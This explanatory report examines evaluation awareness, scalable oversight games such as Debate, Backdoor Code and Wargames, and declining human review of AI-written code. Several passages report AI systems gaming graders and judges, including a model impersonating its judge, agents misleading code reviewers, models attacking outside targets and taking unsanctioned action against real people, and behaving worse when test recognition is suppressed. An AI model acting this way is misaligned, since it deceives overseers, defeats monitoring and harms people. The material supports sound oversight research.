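A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. To measure how recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to change the recognition while keeping the task the same. Anthropic does this by finding a pattern in the model's activations that distinguishes tests from real use, then suppressing it while the model works. According to Longterm Wiki, an online compilation, this reduced how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested from 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on the pattern, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

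Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. Suppressing one pattern moderately increased misaligned behaviour, to a rate above that of Claude Opus 4.5 but below that of Sonnet 4.5, according to the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Random changes to the activations had much smaller effects, so general disruption of the model probably doesn't explain the result. The increase was mostly in cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions. Anthropic offers two explanations, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests. Or it may identify misuse partly by noticing that a request looks staged, in which case the same suspicion would also protect against misuse in real use.

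Results for Claude Mythos Preview were similar. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that suppressing the model's recognition of tests made it cooperate more with misuse but changed deception and power-seeking little. This is mildly reassuring about active loss of control, though suppression may not remove recognition completely.

A simpler method is to tell the model whether anyone is watching. Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule that required them to set aside a value such as sympathy. They told the models either that someone might monitor their answers or that nobody would. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that average compliance differed between the two conditions by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. The dilemmas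 were low-stakes, and the wording of the rules varied.

A model that recognises a test can also behave worse in it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experimental version of Claude that Anthropic trained on faulty tasks that rewarded cheating. The model still refused ordinary requests to help with terrorism or to escape to the internet, but it went along with them when Anthropic told it that a grader would score its work and made the grader visible. All six normal models that Hsu and Arnesen studied also did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

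The researchers attribute this to the models often misjudging the purpose of the test, which was to check whether a model respects a warning, such as a message denying it access to a file. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed this correctly, but 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was whether they could resist malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning itself for an attack. Because the researchers observed these beliefs rather than assigning them, confusing scenarios could have caused both the wrong guesses and the failures. They also caution that the test cases matched real ones only approximately.

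Recognising a test can make a model's results better or worse, so evaluators cannot correct for it just by lowering the model's score. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra is an example. OpenAI gave the model extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a forbidden shortcut nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the test was easy to recognise and that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half the runs where it did not take the shortcut. OpenAI says this reasoning was largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible, which is different from spotting the trap.

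OpenAI has better evidence from the replayed coding tasks. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 53% less often for Astra than for Sol, and about 57% less often among tasks where neither model mentioned a test. Tasks where a model mentioned a test therefore don't explain the improvement, but Astra could still have behaved better because it recognised tests without saying so. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's own tests were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra recognised the tests so often and Apollo had only three days.

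AISI faced the opposite problem when Astra attacked outside targets in its simulations. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might attack only when it correctly believes no real system is at risk. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped.

### What evaluators can do

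Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper from June 2026, describes replaying part of a past conversation and letting a new model continue it. Models said they were being tested about as rarely in these replays as in real use. For 8 of the 11 types of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed substantially, the replays gave a better forecast than the previous model's record.

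When a judge compared each GPT-6 Astra replay with the original conversation, it picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. But Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of replays, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations, which came from a mix of models. A simulated tool can reveal the test by returning inconsistent results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

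Replays also miss rare events. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks, and its monitor found no case in which Astra's actions were part of a broader plan against people's intentions. Even if the monitor missed nothing, the true rate could be as high as one in 18,000 at 95% confidence, or about 55 cases a day at a million tasks a day. Ordinary work seldom requires dangerous capabilities, so replays reveal little about them.

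Realistic tests of those capabilities carry risks. AISI gives some of the agents it tests access to the open internet, and in July 2026 agents in these tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Isolating the test environment is safer, but it makes the test easier to recognise and may not hide much from the agent. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated environments had worked out the institute's name and inferred a human operator's identity.

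Testers can look for hidden ability by training the model further on similar tasks. A handful of examples can teach it little, so a large jump in its score suggests that it already had the skill. A jump after more training is harder to interpret, because the training may have created the ability. If the score stays low, the testers may have chosen the wrong examples, but a model that still fails after several serious attempts is less likely to be hiding the ability.

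Examining a model's activations can reveal that it recognises a test even when its output doesn't mention this, and suppressing that recognition gives a direct estimate of how much it affects the model's behaviour. The method is limited by how well researchers understand the patterns they find. thezvi notes that suppression in Opus 4.6 reduced stated recognition but had little effect on unstated recognition. Strong interventions can also damage a model's general performance, which would look like a lack of ability. Outside testers may not have the access they need. OpenAI did not even let Apollo see GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning, so Apollo had to compare Astra with an older model.

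Observing a model after release avoids most of the problem, since the work is real even if the model sometimes classifies it as a test. Observation can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, and developers can turn these into new tests. OpenAI did this after incidents with a long-running model used by its own staff, and found that improving the model's results on the new tests made it safer in actual use. But observers learn only about behaviour that occurs and that they notice. A dangerous capability may stay hidden until someone requests a task that uses it, and by then the model may have thousands of users.

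## How does a capability gap change the odds that oversight works?

Even if the software company knew exactly how capable its agent was, it would still need to know how quickly the engineer's chance of catching a bad edit falls as the agent becomes more capable relative to her. Researchers study this problem under the name scalable oversight, which covers methods for a weaker overseer, often helped by AI, to judge the work of a stronger system. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate the overseer's chance of success from its abilities and those of the system it oversees, using AI models as the overseers.

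### Oversight as a game

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between a "Houdini", which tries to get something past the overseer, and a "Guard", which tries to stop it. In early 2025 they had up to 14 language models play both roles against one another. From the results they gave each model two Elo ratings, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win:

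P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

P is the Guard's chance of winning, G is the Guard's rating, and H is the Houdini's rating. If the ratings are equal, each side wins half the time. A Guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of games.

These ratings measure skill at one game. For general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They plot game skill against general ability as a line with three parts. Below a certain level of general ability, a model cannot play the game at all, so the line is flat and small improvements don't help. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as the game allows, and then the line is flat again. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one has more general ability. The researchers tested this shape on a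 simple counting game with a known winning strategy, and the models' ratings roughly followed it.

The slope of the middle part is the number of points of game skill a model gains per point of general ability. If the slope is steeper for Houdinis than for Guards, oversight gets harder with each generation of models, even if the company upgrades its overseer at the same rate.

A company could also build a chain of overseers. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Each capability gap is smaller, but every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step.

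Suppose a new model is 400 points above the Guard in general ability but only as good at evading as the Guard is at catching, and that both skills rise one point for each point of general ability. If the Guard oversees the new model directly, it has a 50% chance of success. If the Guard instead oversees a model halfway between them, which then oversees the new model, the overseer has a 200-point advantage at each step. Each step then has a 76% chance of success, and the chance that both succeed is 58%. With three steps, the total falls to 56%. If the evader has the advantage when general ability is equal, the researchers find that a single step works best, because each extra step mainly adds another chance to fail.

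### Why the four games differ

Engels and colleagues applied this model to four games. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a third judges which is right. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers discuss and vote to identify a hidden opponent before it eliminates too many of them. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini changes a program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong output for one chosen input, and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped.

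The last column gives the chance that oversight succeeds when the target is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability and the company uses the best number of steps.

| Game | Guard's skill as general ability rises | Houdini's skill as general ability rises | Modelled success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster than the Houdini's | Rises | 13.5% |
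| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest rate mainly because the judge chooses between two answers. Its 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The trend in Debate is more encouraging than the rate, since more capable models were better judges but not more persuasive debaters. On one of the four question sets, though, more capable models were hardly better judges.

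In Wargames, as in Debate, general ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini. The low success rate of 9.4% must therefore come mostly from the starting balance, which strongly favoured the escaping AI. That balance depends partly on how easily the narrator lets an AI escape, so the rate isn't an estimate of how often a real monitor would succeed.

The Backdoor Code figure may be too pessimistic for simple backdoors. Even the strongest Houdinis did not win significantly more than half their games against the weakest Guards. More capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. Once every model can write a working backdoor, this advantage should stop growing. However, real attackers can spread a backdoor across several files, which the game did not allow.

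All four figures are extrapolations, because they are for a 400-point gap and the models in the study spanned only 274 points of general ability. The calculation also assumes that neither side's skill levels off and that a failure at one step doesn't make failure at the next more likely. The differences between the games are more informative than the percentages, because they suggest that the design of an oversight task can matter as much as the size of the gap.

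### What a measurement error does to the odds

Suppose a company measures its agent as 200 points better at evading review than its overseer is at catching it. The formula gives the overseer a 24% chance. If that measurement is off by up to 200 points in either direction, the true chance could be anywhere from 9% to 50%. A poor harness or deliberate underperformance would make the agent look weaker than it is, so the true chance would be closer to 9%. Chatbot Arena's margins of error for these models were only a few points, but such precise general ratings would not settle the matter, because voters were not rating how well a model hides a backdoor.

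If failures do little harm and are easy to reverse, the company can start from the 24% estimate and correct it by counting what its overseer misses. If a failure cannot be undone, the company may learn the true figure only when the failure happens, so it should go ahead only if the plan would be acceptable at the 9% figure.

Errors in estimating the overseer's advantage matter even at high success rates, because companies need oversight to work repeatedly. Engels and colleagues suggest calculating a "control half-life", the time until the chance of having kept control throughout falls to 50%. Suppose oversight faces one serious test a month, each test is independent, and the chance of success is 99% each time. The half-life is then 69 months, or nearly six years. If the company has overestimated its overseer's advantage by 200 points, the monthly chance is 96.9% and the half-life is only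 22 months. If it has underestimated the advantage by the same amount, the half-life is about 18 years. The company could observe a year of perfect results in all three cases.

### Debate and weak-to-strong training

The best-known proposal for closing the gap is AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. A second strong system argues against the first. If one makes a false claim, the other can point to the flaw, and the judge has to check only the point in dispute. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises their theoretical result that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing time could decide a class of problems called PSPACE, which is thought to include many that the judge could not solve alone. In practice, debaters are imperfect, and confident language may sway judges.

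In weak-to-strong training, developers train a strong model on the answers of a weaker one and see whether it becomes better than its teacher. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the measure that Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score the strong model, the student, reaches when it learns from correct answers. If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student it trains scores 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered two thirds of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling. Burns and colleagues found that a GPT-4-level model could recover a substantial fraction of this gap with only a GPT-2-level teacher.

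The student improves on its teacher only if it doesn't copy the teacher's mistakes too closely. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) shows mathematically that, with unlimited training data, a student that overfits to its teacher's answers falls back to the teacher's level. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding more of the teacher's labels eventually erased the student's gain. A smaller gap also helped in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), where a teacher closer in size to the student produced larger improvements.

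### When debate helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigated why debate has had mixed results. Strong models answered programming problems and visual puzzles whose answers a computer could check, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. In one condition, called consultancy, the strong model alone argued for its answer. In the debate condition, a second copy of the strong model could agree or object.

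Debate improved judging in three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. The gains were about 7 to 16 percentage points on a score that weights right and wrong answers equally, and came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In one of the pairs where debate didn't help, researchers reviewed a sample of the judge's correct verdicts. Without a critic, the judge had checked the answer for itself in 67% to 82% of them. With a critic, it had started to summarise the critic's opinion instead, and checked the answer for itself in only 16% to 31%.

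A capability gap can therefore help an overseer that has one of the stronger systems working for it. In the software company, a second agent that pointed to the faulty line in an edit would help the engineer much more if she checked that line than if she counted the agent's opinion as a vote. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the three that succeeded were also the most capable.

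The critic's first objection produced nearly all of the benefit. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a company could use a single independent critique instead of a full debate.

None of these models had been trained to win debates. Training makes the judge's job harder because a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate prevents this. The team at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its answer. The judge never saw the correct answers and did not change during training.

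Without a critic, the model learned to deceive the judge by inserting comments impersonating the judge. By 60% of the way through training, it did so in almost every answer. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic trained alongside it, the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and did not collapse afterwards. Training with an automatic answer checker reached 77.3%, so debate with the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the checker. The judge could solve only about 67% of the problems itself, so it was supervising a model that had become clearly better at them.

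The gain in accuracy was small, at two percentage points. It matters more that the accuracy lasted, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also ruled out detailed explanations. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them as real. Letting the first model reply restored most of the lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

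People might respond to debates differently from AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments, with 507 people in total, about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In the basic design, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single model argued for one answer.

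A result of 57.6% is modest when guessing between two options would score 50%. Part of the debate group's gain may also be a return towards chance, because it began well below 50%, unlike the group that heard one model. The improvement on related questions that the debates had not covered was not statistically significant. Groups using weighted voting did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

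The results for AI judges were inconsistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. None of the group methods significantly improved AI judges' accuracy, even with more judges on the panel. A company that wants to replace its human reviewers with a panel of weaker models can't assume debate will help the panel as it helped people.

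### Is checking easier than producing?

Most of these methods assume that checking work is easier than producing it. Trying a combination on a lock takes seconds, while finding the combination may take days. If oversight is like this, a weaker overseer can supervise a much stronger system. Elasky and colleagues found some support for this idea in models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems on their own but correctly judged 76% to 91% of answers. Part of the difference arises because judging an answer is a yes-or-no question, which a guess often gets right. Checking was also easier than solving in the two pairs where debate failed, so this advantage does not guarantee good oversight.

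Formal proofs are the best case for oversight. The capability gap matters very little because a computer can check a proof in Lean just as reliably whether a student or a superhuman system wrote it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, since a perfect proof of the wrong theorem would also pass the check. Proofs in ordinary language are much less safe to rely on. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, list convincing but false mathematical proofs among the errors that current models make.

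Tested code is a weaker case, because tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include. They catch accidental bugs in those situations well, but an agent that wants to hide a fault can place it elsewhere. Every successful backdoor in Engels and colleagues' game passed the program's tests. Tests can therefore make up for much of an overseer's lack of skill when an agent makes honest mistakes, but they protect her less when the agent is working against her.

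Even in mathematics, checking an answer can require solving the problem. The judge in the Google DeepMind experiment had to decide whether the final answer was right. A solution with a flawed step can still reach the right answer, so after finding a flaw the judge might have to solve the whole problem itself.

Long plans are harder to check because nobody can run them in advance. Suppose the company's agent proposes a two-year plan to rebuild the payment system. The engineer can check each calculation, but she can't test whether customers will accept the new system or whether a supplier will still exist in a year. She may not learn that the plan was bad until the company has dismantled the old system.

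Bowkis and colleagues describe research tasks as ranging from "crisp", with clear standards of success, to "fuzzy", where experts may reasonably disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is consistently wrong. For example, many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until new experiments and a new theory changed their minds. Science usually recovers from such errors because researchers keep testing ideas, but a developer that wrongly concludes a powerful AI is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

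Breaking a research question into small pieces helps only if people can combine the answers correctly. Suppose three safety tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous tendency. All three will miss it only 0.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but could miss it up to 20% of the time if they rely on the same mistaken assumption. An overseer could check each test carefully and still be far too confident in the combined result. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-generated research makes this problem worse, because agents with the same training are likely to share blind spots.

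They also expect human review to miss more of the errors in AI research. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes only the mistakes people notice. Models can also make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, such as giving a deception test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate might help by turning a vague judgement into specific objections, but they have not tested this on open-ended work. A debater might, for example, point out an uncontrolled factor in an experiment. For now, the strongest evidence that weaker systems can supervise stronger ones comes from tasks with answers that researchers can check independently.

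### Can AI systems do the alignment research?

If people cannot keep up with AI systems, AI might do some of the research on making those systems behave as people intend, known as alignment research. In April 2026, Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong training. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and compared results in a shared forum. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents recovered 97% of the performance gap, while human researchers recovered 23%. The Decoder reported that the results then "vanished in production".

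In August 2026, a larger study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get around safety training. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried to improve the model's scores on several benchmarks. The researchers kept another benchmark hidden to see whether the improvements were real.

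For all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved results on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced bad behaviour in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents conversations to provoke such behaviour. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while the best human idea closed 20%.

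The comparison with humans is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. It used 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety. They had up to eight hours to develop a method but could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck would have raised it. The comparison does show that agents can try far more ideas, at roughly $4 an hour for computing, compared with $150 for each human researcher.

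The check for side effects was also crude. The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, but they could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten chosen methods made the model worse at following precise instructions, by about 10 to 12 points for five of the problems.

Chen and colleagues also tried an arrangement closer to a weaker system overseeing a stronger one. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on the same Petri audits that produced the 65%, so that figure could overstate the improvement in behaviour the audits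 don't cover. The two models were only two points apart on Epoch AI's capability index, so the result is weak evidence about larger gaps.

The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had rerun the same model hoping for a luckier score. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its code. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. But the reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots. The researchers also note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

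The study is good evidence that AI can speed up work on problems people already know how to measure. Scores determined which methods succeeded, so nobody had to judge whether an agent's research argument was sound. The study is much weaker evidence that AI can help people find problems they have not thought to test for. After its models were involved in real security incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment that severe. An agent working only to improve audit scores would have had no reason to fix that misalignment.

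## How well do people oversee AI systems now?

The overseers in most of those experiments were AI models working on questions with known answers. In workplaces, the overseer is usually a person who has other things to do and no known answers to check against. Experiments suggest that people who use AI advice often fail to correct the system when it is wrong. Records from software projects suggest that people are also checking a shrinking share of what AI systems produce.

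### Relying too much on the system

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. The software company's engineer shows it when she approves a bad edit because the agent described it confidently, or when she overlooks a fault because an automatic checker raised no warning.

A reviewer who overrules an AI system can make its results worse. Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a reviewer overrules ten of its answers at random. On average, she would fix one wrong answer and replace nine right answers with wrong ones, so the number of correct answers would fall to 82. To improve on the system, she has to be right more than half the time when she disagrees with it.

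*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the main review of this research, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, so it predates current systems. On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Combinations tended to lose accuracy on decisions and did better on creating content. They outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

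This pattern is discouraging for oversight, because the AI will be better than the person on more and more tasks. But a reviewer who lowers average accuracy can still be useful if she prevents a serious mistake. An engineer who wrongly rejects several good edits a week may still be worth her salary if she stops the one that would delete the customer database.

Explaining an AI's answers to people has helped little on its own. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations across their 106 experiments. An explanation seems to help more when it argues against the answer, as the critics did in some of the debate experiments. In *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (Saunders,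 Yeh and colleagues, 2022), critiques written by a language model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed.

Oversight also depends on whether reviewers feel accountable and how they learned their skills. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. It also cites Shen and Tamkin's 2026 randomised experiments on developers learning a new programming library. Developers who used AI were not significantly faster on average, understood the library less well, and were worse at reading and debugging code, which are the skills a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. A company whose junior staff learn by using AI in this way may have fewer competent reviewers in five years.

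### What happened at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a program that colleagues normally review before someone merges them into the main version. The study covers 196,212 pull requests.

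By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025. Only part of this increase was due to AI. Using AI accounted for a rise of about 1.5 times in the researchers' more cautious estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month.

| Measure | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
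| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer commented | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. A reviewer who approves a pull request without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or may not have checked it properly.

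By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. These were no less likely to get a human review than the same developer's other pull requests that month, and they received about 9% more human comments. This suggests that reviewers were more overloaded than complacent about AI code in particular. The company kept up by letting work bypass its human reviewers, and late in the study it began to approve some changes automatically.

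### What merge and revert rates can reveal

Even so, He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted down by six percentage points. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) declined slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

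The merge rate is very weak evidence about the quality of review, because reviewers largely determine it. If they all stopped reading and approved everything, it would go up.

Reverts are better evidence, since careless review should let through more faults that someone later has to undo. But a revert happens only if someone notices the fault. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes are faulty, reviewers catch 40 of them, and users or colleagues soon notice half of the other ten. The company sees five reverts, and five faults remain. Now suppose overloaded reviewers catch only 20. Thirty faults get through, and because fewer people read the code, colleagues notice only a sixth. The company again sees five reverts, but 25 faults remain in the product.

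Nobody knows whether this happened at the company. AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the agents may have written better code than the developers used to. The flat revert rate makes many obvious breakages unlikely, but it cannot rule out slow damage, such as code that nobody can maintain, or security holes that stay harmless until an attacker finds them. The revert rate would be least useful for detecting a fault that an agent hid on purpose, since the agent would have good reason to choose one that nobody would notice.

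The company is also a single, unusual case. It did not limit spending on AI tools, and many of its code repositories were new.

### Open-source projects and AI laboratories

Human reviewers in open-source AI projects are also writing fewer comments for the amount of code they review. Bodkin and colleagues compared pull requests across 224 organisations from early 2024, before coding agents were common, with those from late 2025 to mid-2026. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the later period. By June 2026, the number of human review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% on other changes.

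Outside the most automated accounts, the share of changes that someone reviewed held up well. It stayed at about 80% when no AI use was detected and was typically about eight percentage points lower when it was. That gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. People may therefore be writing about as many comments as before, spread over much more code. The decline in comments relative to the amount of code doesn't prove that people read less carefully, since clean code needs fewer comments and AI reviewers may already have made the obvious ones.

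The most automated accounts, which merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, had much less review. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and under 30% by 2026, or about 40% counting only projects active throughout. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in open-source work generally, most pull requests that a person wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Newcomers, who had little history in the project, had their AI-assisted pull requests resolved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Among pull requests written without AI, newcomers waited longer than core members.

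Most evidence from inside the leading AI companies is self-reported. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Claude at least collaborates in more than 90% of the work. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and nobody outside the company has published a check of them. Bodkin and colleagues point out that, under this definition, a person can approve a result without understanding it.

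They also quote Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, on how many agents may run at once. In the final stage of his scheme for adopting AI, hundreds to thousands of agents run, Claude starts most of them, and people step in only for exceptions. Cherny places Anthropic one stage earlier and moving towards this, so his numbers are not a count of the agents it runs today. A person overseeing 500 agents in an eight-hour day would have less than a minute for each.

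Some researchers say they have largely stopped reading what the agents write. OpenAI's Daniel Selsam, whom Bodkin and colleagues also quote, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," and said that his colleagues depend more and more on the models to see what is going on. A few such remarks can't establish how common this is, but the people making them have little reason to exaggerate.

### The oversight gap

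*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much people achieve, because less review is a problem only if the work still needs it. Oversight here requires both understanding the research process and using that understanding to steer it. The paper separates the oversight people achieve from their capacity for it, meaning the expertise, time and tools they could use, because an organisation may have capacity it chooses not to use.

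The software company can roughly measure its gap in oversight in hours of careful review. Suppose the agent's daily edits need six hours of review, and the engineer could spare three but spends two. The gap is four hours. If she used all her spare time, the gap would shrink to three hours. If the agent then made twice as many edits, it would grow to nine.

Automating research can increase the need for oversight while reducing people's ability to provide it. Agents produce more work that needs review, may make more errors than people, and may speed up research so much that each decision carries higher stakes. Companies may also employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work. The results may become harder to understand, for instance if they depend on new mathematics.

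Automation can also narrow the gap. Agents could take over routine work and leave people more time for review, although Chan and colleagues note that a company might use that time to make its models more capable. Better agents may make fewer mistakes, and AI tools could do some of the checking. A company can also monitor an agent continuously, which no employee would accept. Agents leave extensive logs, including their written reasoning, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's. However, developers report that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing.

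People can sometimes skip reading code without losing oversight. Chan and colleagues compare AI tools with high-level programming languages, which let people build complex software without writing the low-level instructions the machine runs. Programmers can ignore those instructions because compilers, the programs that produce them, very rarely make mistakes. An agent has to interpret a vague request and may do so differently each time, so a company needs much more evidence before it can treat an agent like a compiler.

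Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators of automation and its effects. Several of them bear on oversight:

- the share of AI-produced work that turns out to have defects, sorted by how much review it had and how long each defect took to find
- how often a company's oversight catches an AI system that testers have told to sabotage research
- how much of their time researchers spend checking AI output
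- how far AI systems shape major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run
- how many times AI systems have tried to subvert real research, and how serious each attempt was
- which actions AI systems may take without human approval.

The first comes closest to measuring the gap and takes the most work. With it, He and colleagues could have checked whether changes approved without comment had more defects than changes with comments. But it counts only the defects that someone eventually finds, so it shares the weakness of the revert rate. The sabotage tests avoid this problem because the testers know what they planted, but a model may hide a fault in ways the testers did not think of.

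None of these indicators directly measures whether people understand the work they approve. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this with "comprehension audits", which resemble the oral examination for a doctorate. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research at short notice and question the people responsible for it, without letting them use AI to answer. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to hold back any release that depended on that part until somebody could.

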